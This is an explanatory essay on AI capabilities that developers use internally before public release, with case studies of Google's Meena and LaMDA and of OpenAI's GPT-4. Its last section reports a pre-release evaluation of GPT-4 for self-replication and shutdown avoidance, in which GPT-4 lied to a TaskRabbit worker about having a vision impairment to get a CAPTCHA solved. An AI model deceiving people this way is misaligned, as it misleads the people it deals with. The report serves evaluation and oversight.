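# Frontier AI capabilities held internally before release and how they became known

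## When a capability exists, and when the public knows of it

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A small number of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Each company runs a new model internally before customers can use it, and staff test, modify and use the model during that time. Some models may never be released. People outside the companies therefore judge the technology by products that are less capable than the best existing systems, sometimes without knowing that better ones exist.

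The lag is hard to measure because the developers hold most of the evidence. Acharya and Delaney (2025), in *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, put it at months and think internal systems may be well ahead of public ones, particularly in AI research, cybersecurity and biotechnology. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, say "weeks or months" and give a figure for one case, Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities that the company used internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. The two papers share an author and a think tank, so their estimates are hardly independent. According to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, the news site Axios reported in November 2026, citing more than two dozen people, that unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic were far more capable than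 the public ones. Counting the lag in weeks can also mislead, because two months of inside knowledge are worth more when progress is faster, as Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* points out.

Governments can learn much about a model only after its release, when users report on it, researchers probe it, journalists write about it and competitors study it. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, observe that internal use produces no such signals, so a regulator cannot reliably work out which systems exist or what they can do. They contrast this with nuclear power, where American inspectors work on site, and with medicines, where companies must submit trial protocols and results before and during testing. They also think internal use would matter even if every released product were safe, because companies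 use their strongest models to build the next ones and so decide in private what the public will get later.

News of a company's unreleased model is commercially useful to its rivals. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) classify early news of a new training run as sensitive business information. They also warn that competitors could speed up if they learn that a company is moving computing power to internal use.

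METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, argues in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that a developer who builds a model in secret and announces it only at release exposes people to risk without their knowledge or consent. Its example is an image generator without safeguards that can produce a photorealistic picture of any scene. If people know that such a tool exists, METR argues, they can distrust pictures accordingly and are harder to fool.

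### From pretraining to release

Development begins with pretraining, the largest training stage, in which a model learns to predict text or other data. Text models predict one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In post-training, developers train the pretrained model further so that it follows instructions, reasons at length or refuses some requests. Post-training can produce several versions of the same pretrained model. Kwon and Casper describe "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request, which companies use for their own research. Staff may therefore have access to capabilities that the public never gets, even after the model's release.

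Internal deployment starts when the developer begins using the model for real work. Inside the company, a model can have privileges that no outside customer could give it, such as access to private code or the power to launch training runs. In outside testing, people who do not work for the developer evaluate the model. In February and March 2026, for example, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes this exercise, which METR designed to be repeated periodically, independently of any product launch. In limited access, the developer lets chosen partners, customers, testers or officials use the model. Release opens the model to the general public, usually with a system card, the developer's report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards.

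Real projects do not keep to this order. In *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, Pistillo (2026) cites a system card in which Anthropic says it gave staff several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 during late-stage training and that staff use of them grew, so internal deployment had begun before the model was finished. The last stage may also never come. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect companies to keep a growing number of systems internal, possibly for their whole working life, because a company that automates its own research gains more from a strong model than it would from selling access.

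### Whose use counts as internal deployment

Researchers disagree about what "internal deployment" means. Stix and colleagues restrict the term to systems available "exclusively for the developing organization". Kwon and Casper adopt that restriction, and Meta's safety framework has a similar one. Acharya and Delaney loosen it slightly to allow a few outside experts, as Pistillo notes. The term was in use before the restriction. Stix and colleagues drew on the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the field by 96 experts, but the sentence they quote from it describes internal deployment as use by the system's developer, without the word "exclusively".

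Charnock and colleagues reject exclusivity as a criterion and define an internally deployed model as one that performs "privileged tasks", meaning work that materially shapes the developer's research, development or infrastructure. These tasks include AI research, machine learning engineering, producing training data, model evaluation, safety research and maintaining core systems. They argue that most concerns about internal use do not depend on who else has the model. Suppose a company's model writes code for its training runs on Monday and goes on sale on Tuesday. Under the exclusive definition, the internal deployment ends on Tuesday, even though the model's work inside the company and the risks of that work are the same as the day before.

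The older definition still has some merit, because outsiders who cannot examine a model cannot judge how capable it is or what a thief could do with it. Charnock and colleagues accept this, and use a separate term, "unreleased models", for such cases. That seems the better solution, since who can use a model and what its developer does with it are different things and can change at different times.

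Internal deployment here means a developer's use of its own model for real work, such as research or coding, whether or not outsiders also have access. This is somewhat wider than the definition based on privileged tasks, because it also covers use by a company's legal or personnel department. An unreleased model is a trained or partly trained model that the general public cannot use, even if its existence is known or some outsiders have limited access.

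### Abilities that nobody has drawn out

When pretraining ends, even the developer does not know everything the model can do. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a November 2026 essay from OpenAI, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki distinguishes creating a model with hard-to-predict abilities from eliciting those abilities later. Elicitation can involve better prompts, fine-tuning (further training on chosen material) or reinforcement learning (training that rewards good results).

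The measure available to a developer straight after pretraining is perplexity, which scores how well the model predicts text held back from its training. The logarithm of perplexity is the average of −ln *p* over all the tokens in a test set, where *p* is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. Lower is better. Pachocki gives log perplexities on OpenAI's internal code of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a later model that began to solve open problems in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 assigned the right token a typical probability of about 37 per cent, and the later model about 47 per cent.

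Nobody could have predicted the mathematical ability from that difference. Fluent conversation appeared at around 0.99 and productive step-by-step reasoning at around 0.91, and Pachocki stresses that it was not clear beforehand that these abilities would appear at these scores. He expects further abilities at 0.68 to 0.7 but does not know which, and adds that "we may not be testing for them today". A developer may therefore have a model with a particular ability for some time before anyone tries the right task. What a model can do also depends on the set-up around it. Stix and colleagues count prompts and searchable databases as parts of an AI system because they strongly influence what it can do, so the same trained model may fail at a task in one set-up and succeed in another.

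It is debatable how much of a finished model's ability was already present after pretraining. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, differ little on OpenAI's graph, and infers that the company's progress between them came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. Pachocki himself acknowledges that reasoning at length drastically raises ability without improving perplexity. Despite its limits, the graph is a rare measurement of the lag between public and internal models. Mowshowitz notes a further gap between GPT-6.2 and OpenAI's next internal model. Going by the dates in Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 only five days before the essay.

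It makes more sense to date a capability from the first evidence of a model using it than from when the ability was latent. GPT-4 could already make productive use of step-by-step reasoning, which prompted OpenAI to train for it. If latent abilities counted, the reasoning of much later models would date from GPT-4's pretraining, and OpenAI would seem to have spent years hiding an ability it had not yet built.

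### Four dates and two intervals

Each case therefore needs four dates. The existence date is the earliest date on which evidence shows the capability working inside the developer. The report date is the date of the first credible public report specific enough to identify the capability, so a rumour that a company is training something large does not count. The confirmation date is the date on which the developer confirms the capability. It matters because until then the public has only other people's accounts, which the developer may correct. If the developer is the first to report the capability, the report and confirmation dates are the same. The public access date is the first day the general public can use the capability, so a trial for selected customers does not count.

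Two intervals follow from these dates:

undisclosed period = first credible report − existence date

release delay = public access − existence date

A hypothetical model finishes training on 1 March, and staff begin to use it on 1 April. A newspaper reports its capabilities on 1 June, and the developer releases it on 1 September. The undisclosed period is 92 days and the release delay is 184 days if both are counted from the end of training, or 61 and 153 days if they are counted from the start of staff use.

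The right start date depends on the records. If the developer tested the finished model on 1 March and the results showed the ability, the capability existed on that day. If employees first noticed it at work in April, the April date is safer. Often the evidence supports only a minimum interval, such as "at least six weeks". Existence dates can be disputed even for famous models, including GPT-4's date of August 2022.

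The choice of start date does not affect the difference between the two intervals, which is the time when the public knew of the model but could not use it. Moving the start from 1 March to 1 April shortens both intervals by 31 days, so the difference stays at 92 days. It can therefore be exact even when the existence date is a guess. If a model has not been released, the release delay has no end date, and one can say only how long it has lasted so far.

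### Existence, ability and method

A developer can keep secret that a model exists, how capable it is, or how it works, and each of these can become public at a different time. A company may announce that a new model is in training without describing its abilities, or publish a remarkable result without explaining the method. Pachocki's essay gives figures for how well OpenAI's models predict code but leaves out the techniques behind the improvement. He acknowledges that even these figures give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands. The undisclosed period covers only existence and ability, so it ends once outsiders can tell what the model does, even if the method stays secret for years.

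There are decent reasons for some of this secrecy. METR concedes that hiding a model's existence or abilities gives some protection against theft, and that stolen algorithmic secrets could let others build dangerous models. It compares responsible disclosure to how researchers handle software security holes, which they do not announce as soon as they find them. Charnock and colleagues propose high-level summaries for the public, with sensitive details going to regulators and trusted outside experts. Neither argument supports giving the public or a government no information.

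Outsiders learn of unreleased capabilities in several ways. The developer may publish a paper, an announcement, a test result or a system card. Employees may talk to reporters, or someone may leak a document. A configuration error can expose private files to the public. An incident outside the company can force it to explain what happened, and a lawsuit or other legal filing can put internal facts on record. Outside evaluators sometimes publish their findings. A single case may involve several of these. For example, a leak can reveal that a model exists months before a system card gives the date staff began using it.

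## Google's unreleased chatbots, 2020 to 2023

Between 2020 and 2023 Google had two chatbots, Meena and its successor LaMDA, that the public could not freely use. Google disclosed their existence, their size and much of the method behind them, but outsiders had to rely on Google's own tests and on conversations that Google or its employees chose to show. The company changed course only after OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and it announced a public chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023.

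### Meena

Daniel De Freitas, a Google engineer, started Meena as a side project around 2018. The project stayed secret until a research paper revealed it in January 2020, according to *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a March 2023 Wall Street Journal report republished by Fox Business.

In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) described a neural network with 2.6 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. They trained it for 30 days on 40 billion words of public social media conversations. Its perplexity was 10.2, which means its uncertainty about the next token was roughly that of a choice among ten equally likely tokens. To answer a message, the system generated 20 candidate responses at random and sent the one it gave the highest probability.

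The team also measured conversation quality by asking paid crowdworkers whether each response made sense and, if it did, whether it was specific to what had come before. If someone says "I love tennis", the reply "That's nice" makes sense but would fit dozens of other remarks. The final score is the average of the two percentages. The second question matters because a trivial program that answered "I don't know" to every question and "ok" to every statement scored 70 per cent for making sense but zero for being specific, which gave it an average of 35 per cent.

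In free conversation Meena scored 79 per cent and people scored 86. Mitsuku, a chatbot that had won a well-known competition five times, scored 56, and XiaoIce, a Chinese chatbot, scored 31. These figures make Meena look somewhat better than it was. The testers used the free web version of Mitsuku, which its makers said was not the version that had competed. XiaoIce was built to keep users engaged over a long period, which the test did not measure. Neither question gave credit for general knowledge, although crowdworkers were supposed to mark obviously false statements as not making sense.

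Adiwardana and colleagues also found that versions of Meena with lower perplexity scored higher in conversation (R² = 0.93). This was useful to competitors because it suggested that a bigger model trained only to predict text better would also talk better. Google published a set of Meena's conversations too.

Google did not release the chatbot, Meena. In the company's announcement, *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything*, Adiwardana and Luong (2020) cited safety and bias as the reasons for not offering outside researchers even a demonstration, and said that Google might share the trained model in the coming months. MIT Technology Review told its readers that they could not talk to Meena yet. The team had asked for a limited release like the one OpenAI gave its text generator GPT-2. Gaurav Nemade, then Meena's product manager, told the Journal that Google's leaders refused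 because the chatbot did not meet the company's principles on safety and fairness.

### What Google published about LaMDA

Noam Shazeer, who had helped invent the Transformer (the neural network design behind most language models), then joined the project. The team gave the model more data and computing power and renamed it LaMDA, for Language Model for Dialogue Applications. People familiar with the work told the Journal that as early as 2020, De Freitas and Shazeer were looking for ways to build LaMDA into Google Assistant, the company's voice helper. The Assistant team began experiments in which LaMDA answered users' questions. This is the earliest evidence of LaMDA in use inside Google, though it comes from unnamed sources and is dated only to the year.

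Google first presented LaMDA to the public on 18 May 2021, at its annual developer conference. Tech Brew's *Google I/O included a conversation with Pluto* (2021) described the demonstration, in which LaMDA posed as Pluto and then as a paper aeroplane. Both conversations were recordings, and the Journal's sources said that researchers had prepared them only days earlier, after a last-minute showing to chief executive Sundar Pichai. In the accompanying announcement, *LaMDA*, Google claimed that the model could talk freely about "a seemingly endless number of topics" and warned that language models can reproduce bias, hateful speech and misinformation. The announcement did not include the model's size or any test scores. 9to5Google noted that LaMDA was not live in any product.

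*LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) gave the figures eight months later, in January 2022. The largest version of the model had 137 billion parameters, about 50 times as many as Meena. Its training text contained 1.56 trillion words of public conversations and web pages, nearly 40 times as many as Meena's, and pretraining took 57.7 days on 1,024 of Google's AI chips.

Google's researchers then fine-tuned LaMDA for three purposes. For quality, crowdworkers held 6,400 conversations with LaMDA, and others judged whether each response was sensible, specific and interesting. For safety, crowdworkers held another 8,000 conversations, sometimes deliberately trying to provoke harmful answers, and raters marked the responses that violated Google's safety objectives. LaMDA learned from these judgements to predict how people would rate its responses.

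In use, the system generated several candidates for each turn of the conversation. It discarded those with a poor predicted safety rating and ranked the rest by this score, where *P* is the predicted probability that a rater would approve:

score = 3 × *P*(sensible) + *P*(specific) + *P*(interesting)

For example, a dull candidate with probabilities of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.2 scores 3.2, while a lively one with 0.7, 0.8 and 0.6 scores 3.5, so the user sees the lively one. The triple weight on sense protects against nonsense without always favouring the blandest answer.

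The third purpose was factual grounding, or tying claims to sources. Crowdworkers used a search system to check LaMDA's statements and rewrote the unsupported ones, and LaMDA learned to do the same. It drafted an answer, sent a query to a search system, calculator or translator, and revised the draft using the result. In one example, LaMDA first wrote that the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne had inspired the painter Joan Miró, which is implausible because she first exhibited after most of his career was over. After two searches, it dropped the claim and wrote instead that Gascoigne had practised Japanese flower arrangement.

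The finished LaMDA model gave sensible responses 92.3 per cent of the time. Of the responses that made claims about the outside world, raters could trace 73.2 per cent to known sources. LaMDA's responses scored higher for interest than the crowdworkers' own, but Thoppilan and colleagues called this a weak comparison because nobody had trained or paid the workers to be interesting. The model remained well below human level on safety and grounding.

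The paper includes examples of LaMDA's failures. When a user asked how many apples remain if someone with 184,624 gives away 18,371, LaMDA answered 164,292 instead of 166,253. When the user put the question slightly differently, it answered six. In another conversation it correctly denied that Yuri Gagarin had landed on the Moon, then claimed that he had brought back Moon rocks. Thoppilan and colleagues described their work as a recipe from which Google might eventually build production-ready versions.

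By early 2022, specialists outside Google knew a good deal about how LaMDA worked and how often it went wrong. According to *LaMDA* (Cheng and Thoppilan, 2022), researchers within Google used the pretrained model widely, including for work on generating computer programs. Outsiders could not question the model themselves, and few could have reproduced Google's results, because pretraining alone took about 59,000 chip-days. The crowdworkers had talked to LaMDA at length, but Google set the terms and decided what to publish.

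### From Lemoine to the staff meeting

Blake Lemoine, an engineer in Google's Responsible AI organisation, gave the public its first view of LaMDA that Google had not arranged. He began talking to LaMDA as part of his job in autumn 2021 and came to believe it was sentient. The Washington Post published his claim on 11 June 2022 in Tiku's *The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life* (2022). Extracts on Slashdot include his remark that if he hadn't known what it was, he would have thought it was a seven- or eight-year-old who "happens to know physics".

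Google had already put Lemoine on paid leave. According to *LaMDA Comes Alive*, Google's grounds were that he had breached confidentiality by hiring a lawyer to defend LaMDA's right to exist and by speaking to a member of the House Judiciary Committee. Google said in a statement quoted in KTVZ's *No, Google’s AI is not sentient* that its ethicists and technologists had reviewed his concerns and found that the evidence did not support them. Outside researchers agreed with Google on this point, Kahn (2022) reported in *A.I. experts say the Google researcher’s claim that his chatbot became ‘sentient’*. Google had dismissed Lemoine by the end of July, according to Prater (2022).

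Lemoine was probably wrong about sentience, but his disclosure was informative about LaMDA's capability. He published long conversations on religion, literature and the model's supposed fear of being switched off, which showed its fluency better than two short recordings about Pluto and a paper aeroplane could. They also showed that an employee could chat with LaMDA through an ordinary messaging window. Outsiders could not tell how typical the conversations were because they could not repeat them. The argument over whether LaMDA had feelings also drew attention away from the more practical fact that Google had a capable general-purpose chatbot running internally.

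A month before the Post's story, at its 2022 developer conference, Google had announced AI Test Kitchen, a restricted way for outsiders to try LaMDA. Pichai later said on the podcast Cheeky Pint that it was LaMDA in a constrained form. Google did not open sign-ups until 25 August, and it then admitted people in small groups. They could use the model but could not test it in unrestricted conversation, the ability in dispute. Lemoine told the Journal that Google had considered releasing a version of LaMDA at the same conference but decided against it when his conclusions caused controversy inside the company. Both accounts could be true if Google abandoned an open release and went ahead with the restricted one, though only Lemoine attributes such a decision to the controversy.

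ChatGPT's release made the absence of a public LaMDA a business problem for Google. At a staff meeting in December 2022, an employee asked whether Google had missed an opportunity, given that "we've had LaMDA for a while". CNBC obtained an account of the meeting. According to its report, as reposted by Newsio (2022), Pichai and Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI division, replied that the company had similar capabilities but that mistakes would do it more harm. Dean spoke of "reputational risk" and said that Google had to move "more conservatively than a small startup", according to Entrepreneur. He added that Google was looking to put the technology into real products. The leak revealed that Google's leaders thought LaMDA comparable to ChatGPT and that they gave a commercial reason for holding it back as well as an ethical one.

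CNBC later reported, citing internal documents, that Google was testing chat products and a question-and-answer design for its search page, and that managers were asking more employees for feedback. Google announced Bard about ten weeks after ChatGPT's launch and one day before a Microsoft event on adding OpenAI's technology to the Bing search engine. OpenAI already had the stronger GPT-4 when it launched ChatGPT.

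In a March 2023 Journal report, current and former employees described the repeated refusals and the Assistant experiments. They also said that Pichai had personally asked De Freitas and Shazeer to stay, without promising a release. The two left in late 2021 and founded Character Technologies, which makes chatbots that play characters. The employees' accounts are the only public evidence that LaMDA was in use before 2021.

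### Why Google waited

Statements from before ChatGPT are the best evidence of Google's reasons, because the company did not yet have a rival's success to explain. They are consistent. Google named safety and bias in January 2020, added factual accuracy in May 2021 and published measurements of its shortfalls in January 2022. These statements do not rule out other motives, since a company is more likely to cite ethical concerns in public than worries about income.

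LaMDA did make factual errors, as the paper's figures showed. People who had used tools built on it also told the Journal that the tools sometimes recommended restaurants that did not exist. Such errors were more awkward for Google than for OpenAI because people already relied on Google for correct answers.

Several controversies made Google fear for its reputation. In 2016 Microsoft had withdrawn its chatbot Tay after users goaded it into expressing support for Hitler, and some Google employees worried that Meena could behave similarly. In late 2020 Google had a public dispute with Timnit Gebru, a leading AI ethics researcher, who said it had fired her for refusing to retract a paper on the risks of programs like LaMDA. Google denied firing her and criticised the paper's rigour. Lemoine's claims followed, and the Journal's sources said these episodes left executives wary of public demonstrations.

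In October 2023, Nemade gave Kantrowitz a similar explanation in *Why Google Never Shipped Its ChatGPT Predecessor*, emphasising public relations and Tay. A few months earlier, he had told the Journal about the company's principles. Both reasons can be true, because a chatbot that praises Hitler would breach the principles and disgrace the company. Nemade worked on the chatbot only until 2020, so he is a better witness to Google's refusal to release Meena than to its decisions about LaMDA in 2022. His belief that Google would have held the technology back without pressure from OpenAI is an informed guess.

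The evidence on search revenue is weaker, partly because people cite two different worries. The Journal, citing current and former employees, reports that executives feared an embarrassing chatbot would damage trust in Google and so hurt its advertising business. The other worry is that a good chatbot would replace searches and the advertisements beside them. In ITPro's *‘LaMDA was ChatGPT before ChatGPT’*, Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, recalls colleagues who feared that LaMDA would "undermine our search business". He attributes this fear to sceptical staff in general and does not say that it was the deciding factor. Neither he nor the Journal's sources describe a meeting at which executives rejected LaMDA to protect search, though the incentive to do so is obvious.

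Suleyman complains mainly of disbelief within Google. He says about half the people there were "brutal skeptics" who thought the system would never be safe or stop inventing facts, while the other half saw it as the future of search. Shazeer was milder, saying in a video interview published in January 2023 that the chatbot had "caused a bit of a stir" inside Google and that he and De Freitas decided they would have more luck with a startup. Neither Suleyman nor Shazeer is a neutral judge of Google's caution, since both had left to build competing products and Suleyman now runs Microsoft's AI business. ITPro also says that Suleyman was still at Google when ChatGPT launched, but this conflicts with its own statement that he had co-founded Inflection AI several months earlier. His account is therefore useful evidence of the mood at Google before he left, but much weaker evidence of its final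 months of hesitation.

Pichai has the opposite interest, and his account is more modest than some reports of it. Free Press Journal's *Google Created ChatGPT-Like Tech First But Held Back, Says Sundar Pichai* (April 2026) presents the delay as a deliberate choice of safety over speed. In the interview, Pichai said that the version he saw was "a lot more toxic" and that Google, with its history in search, may have set a higher bar for quality. But he also acknowledged that Google may have missed a signal. He said OpenAI could see its models improving rapidly at writing code, where progress was more obvious than in ordinary language.

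The LaMDA paper partly supports what Pichai said about toxicity. Before fine-tuning, LaMDA answered a question about homeless people with "Send them off to war!" The fine-tuned version gave a humane reply, though its safety scores were still below the crowdworkers'. Pichai did not specify which version he had seen.

On balance, fear for Google's reputation explains most of the delay, and the errors behind that fear were real. The concern appears in both the leaked remarks of December 2022 and later accounts from people with opposing interests. ChatGPT then made Google willing to accept more errors. The company told the Journal that it often reassesses the conditions for releasing a product and that, with so much excitement about the technology, it wanted testers to have Bard "even if it wasn't perfect". LaMDA had improved over the years, according to Google, but invented answers were still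 a problem in February 2023.

### Was LaMDA "ChatGPT before ChatGPT"?

Suleyman has compared LaMDA to ChatGPT, and Pichai called it "an early version of ChatGPT". Kantrowitz judged it equal to ChatGPT and perhaps better. The comparison has some basis, because LaMDA could hold an open-ended conversation well before ChatGPT existed, and *Deanthropomorphising NLP* (2022) notes that its architecture is similar to that of OpenAI's GPT models.

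OpenAI trained ChatGPT with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which human preferences provide the reward that shapes the model's answers. Pichai says that Google had no version of LaMDA trained this way from end to end, and the paper supports his account. Google used human ratings mainly to filter and rank LaMDA's candidate answers, and to choose conversations for further training. Filtering and ranking can keep a bad answer from reaching the user, but only if the model has also produced a good one.

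Google's main tests of LaMDA also covered a narrower range of abilities than the ones that made ChatGPT popular. Google measured whether the next reply in a conversation was sensible, interesting, safe and well sourced. It did not test whether LaMDA could write essays, produce working code or follow long and detailed instructions. LaMDA may have been good at some of these tasks, but that can't be determined from its conversation scores.

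A fair comparison would need the best version of LaMDA from November 2022 and the original ChatGPT, each with its usual filters. Both would answer the same questions, and independent raters would judge the answers without knowing which system had written them. The questions should include coding, long explanations, factual queries and attempts to provoke abuse, and the raters should count refusals as well as errors. The comparison should also include response times and running costs, since a system that works for a few thousand employees may be too slow or expensive for the public. Google's paper compares LaMDA only with its pretrained version and with crowdworkers.

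Bard is the closest thing to a public test of LaMDA, and its first weeks do not support the strongest claims about LaMDA. Google's preview in February contained factual mistakes. Elias reported in *Google execs tell employees in testy all-hands meeting that Bard A.I. isn't…* (2023) that executives tried to distinguish Bard from Google's main product at a staff meeting on 2 March. Still, Microsoft's preview of its new Bing, which used OpenAI's technology, also contained mistakes. Bard was also rushed and based only partly on De Freitas and Shazeer's work, so its faults are a poor guide to the best version of LaMDA inside the company. The evidence supports calling LaMDA an early chatbot of the same general kind as ChatGPT, but it does not show that Google had an equally good product ready to release.

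### LaMDA's dates

LaMDA dates from 2020, some time after Google published Meena on 28 January. Google itself was the first to report the model, in May 2021. The best date for public access is when Bard opened to users. The hosts of a podcast interview with Pichai dated 31 March 2023, reposted in podiumvc's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai on AI, Bard and ChatGPT* (2023), say this happened the previous week.

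| Date or interval | LaMDA |
|---|---|
| Existence date | Between 28 January and 31 December 2020 |
| Report date | 18 May 2021 |
| Confirmation date | 18 May 2021 |
| Public access date | Week of 20 March 2023, through Bard |
| Undisclosed period | 138 to 476 days |
| Release delay | About 809 to 1,147 days |

The ranges are wide only because the month in 2020 is missing. The public knew of LaMDA for about 671 days, or 22 months, before people could use a chatbot based on it. Google was arguably less secretive during the undisclosed period than these ranges suggest, because anyone who had read the Meena paper knew from January 2020 that Google had a chatbot capable of open-ended conversation, and LaMDA was a much larger version of the same project.

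## GPT-4 and the first Claude, 2022 to 2023

When OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022, it already had a much stronger model, GPT-4. ChatGPT ran on a version of GPT-3.5. OpenAI had finished GPT-4's main training in August but did not release it to the public until 14 March 2023. On the same day Anthropic, a company founded by former OpenAI employees, released its first chatbot, Claude. Anthropic had had a version of Claude since the spring of 2022.

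GPT-4 is better documented than the first Claude. OpenAI published test results for several dated versions, and some outsiders who used the model early have described what they saw.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2022 | GPT-4's pretraining ends; OpenAI begins recruiting outside testers |
| September 2022 | Bill Gates watches the model take a biology exam |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT, based on GPT-3.5 |
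| 16 December 2022 | Date of the earliest GPT-4 version with a published exam score |
| January 2023 | OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, dismisses rumours about GPT-4 |
| 7 February 2023 | Microsoft previews a new Bing with an unnamed OpenAI model |
| 9 March 2023 | A Microsoft Germany executive says GPT-4 will arrive the next week |
| 10 March 2023 | OpenAI runs internal adversarial tests on the launch version |
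| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4; Microsoft confirms that Bing uses it |

### What existed in August 2022

GPT-4's pretraining ended in August 2022, which OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* misleadingly gives as the month the model "finished training". OpenAI then fine-tuned it for about six months, according to Ryan Lowe, who co-led the company's team working on making models behave as people intend (Kahn, 2023, *OpenAI’s chief scientist says the company has ‘a recipe for producing magic’*).

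OpenAI had a fair idea of what it would get even before August. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a forecast that the company made shortly after the training run began. It trained a series of smaller models by the same method, none with more than one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power, and fitted a curve to their results:

L(C) = aC^b + c

Here *L* is the loss, also called log perplexity, *C* is the computing power used in training, and *a*, *b* and *c* are constants found by the fit. Because *b* is negative, the loss falls as computing power grows, but never below *c*. The curve accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss.

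Loss does not tell anyone whether a model can write a program, so OpenAI also forecast the results on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. For a chosen subset of the problems it found roughly this relationship:

−average of ln(pass rate) = αC^(−k)

As an invented example, suppose the left side is 0.7 for some model, which means a typical pass rate of about 50 per cent. If *k* is 0.3, ten times the computing power halves the left side to 0.35, and the typical pass rate rises to about 70 per cent. OpenAI recorded its predictions before training finished. They were mostly accurate, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group of problems, and the company left out the 15 hardest. Some abilities still came as a surprise. Larger models had been doing worse on a test called Hindsight Neglect, which asks whether a bet was sensible regardless of how it turned out, but GPT-4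 reversed the trend.

By August 2022, before the later fine-tuning, GPT-4 could already do most of what it would later do in multiple-choice exams. OpenAI gave the multiple-choice parts of its exams to both the pretrained and the post-trained model, and reports in an appendix that they averaged 73.7 and 74.0 per cent. Scores on individual exams changed more. Chemistry rose from 58.3 to 71.7 per cent, for example, while microeconomics fell from 90.0 to 76.7. OpenAI did not compare the two models on written answers, because a pretrained model is bad at following instructions and would have been at a disadvantage.

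### How far ahead of the public model it was

The best-known comparison is the Uniform Bar Exam, which many American states use to license lawyers. GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400 on a simulated version, and GPT-3.5 scored 213. OpenAI estimated that these scores would put GPT-4 at about the 90th percentile of human candidates and GPT-3.5 at about the 10th. Outside researchers from Casetext, a legal software company, and CodeX, a legal technology centre at Stanford, ran the exam.

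The day after GPT-4's release, Kahn noted doubts among machine learning experts about its exam results. In 2024 Eric Martínez, a researcher trained in law and cognitive science, argued that the 90th-percentile score was based on a February sitting of the bar exam, when many candidates had failed the previous July. He estimated that GPT-4 would rank at about the 62nd percentile among first-time candidates and about the 48th among people who passed. On the essays alone, he put it at about the 42nd percentile of first-time candidates.

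This criticism weakens the claim that GPT-4 outperformed nine in ten aspiring lawyers. It affects the comparison between the models much less, because the 85-point difference in their scores does not depend on who else sat the exam.

A better measure of the gap in August 2022 is MMLU, a set of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions on 57 academic and professional subjects. GPT-4 answered 86.4 per cent correctly, compared with 70.0 per cent for GPT-3.5 and 70.7 per cent for the best language model from outside OpenAI. GPT-4 made fewer than half as many errors as GPT-3.5. OpenAI used the pretrained GPT-4 for this test, so nothing the company did to the model after August affected the result.

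A version of GPT-4 dated 16 December 2022, between the launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4, scored 87 out of 150 in the semifinal of the USA Biology Olympiad, a competition for secondary school students. An ordinary version of ChatGPT scored 43. So about two weeks after releasing ChatGPT, OpenAI had a model that scored twice as high on a hard biology exam. All these scores measure the gap in 2022 and 2023 and are no guide to current models.

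The gap was smaller in everyday use. OpenAI's release-day announcement, *GPT-4*, says the difference from GPT-3.5 "can be subtle" in casual conversation and shows only when a task is complex enough. OpenAI also had people compare the models' answers to 5,214 user prompts without knowing which model had written them. They preferred GPT-4's answer to an older GPT-3.5 model's on 70.2 per cent of prompts, but OpenAI reports that the figure fell to 61.1 per cent against GPT-3.5 Turbo, a newer version.

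### Who had it before release

In August 2022, OpenAI began recruiting outside experts as red-teamers, people who deliberately look for a system's failures, to test GPT-4. It eventually engaged more than 50, from fields including chemistry, cybersecurity, nuclear risk, law, education and healthcare. OpenAI gave them a succession of versions, starting with a lightly fine-tuned one that it calls GPT-4-early. It acknowledges that most of the experts had ties to English-speaking Western countries and a background in academia or industry, which probably affected the risks they looked for.

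Andrew White, a professor of chemical engineering at the University of Rochester, was among them. He told the Financial Times, in *OpenAI's red team* (2023), that he had connected GPT-4 to other sources, such as scientific papers, and used it to suggest a new nerve agent. According to OpenAI's published account, red-teamers could not get the model to engineer new biochemical substances. The two accounts may not conflict, since proposing a compound is much easier than designing one that works, and White had added tools to the model. The public learned of White's more alarming account only in April 2023, a month after GPT-4 went on sale.

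OpenAI also gave early access to GPT-4 to the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit whose evaluation team later became METR. The evaluators wanted to know whether GPT-4 could copy itself to new computers, obtain money and avoid being shut down. They put the model in a simple program that let it run code, reason step by step and hand tasks to copies of itself. In one test, GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people for small jobs, and asked for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment.

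That exchange became famous, but overall the evaluators found the versions they tried ineffective at replicating themselves. However, they could not fine-tune the model and did not get the version that OpenAI released. OpenAI says the released version could process more text at once and was better at solving problems in some cases. The evaluators would have needed to fine-tune and test that version before anyone could reliably judge what it could do.

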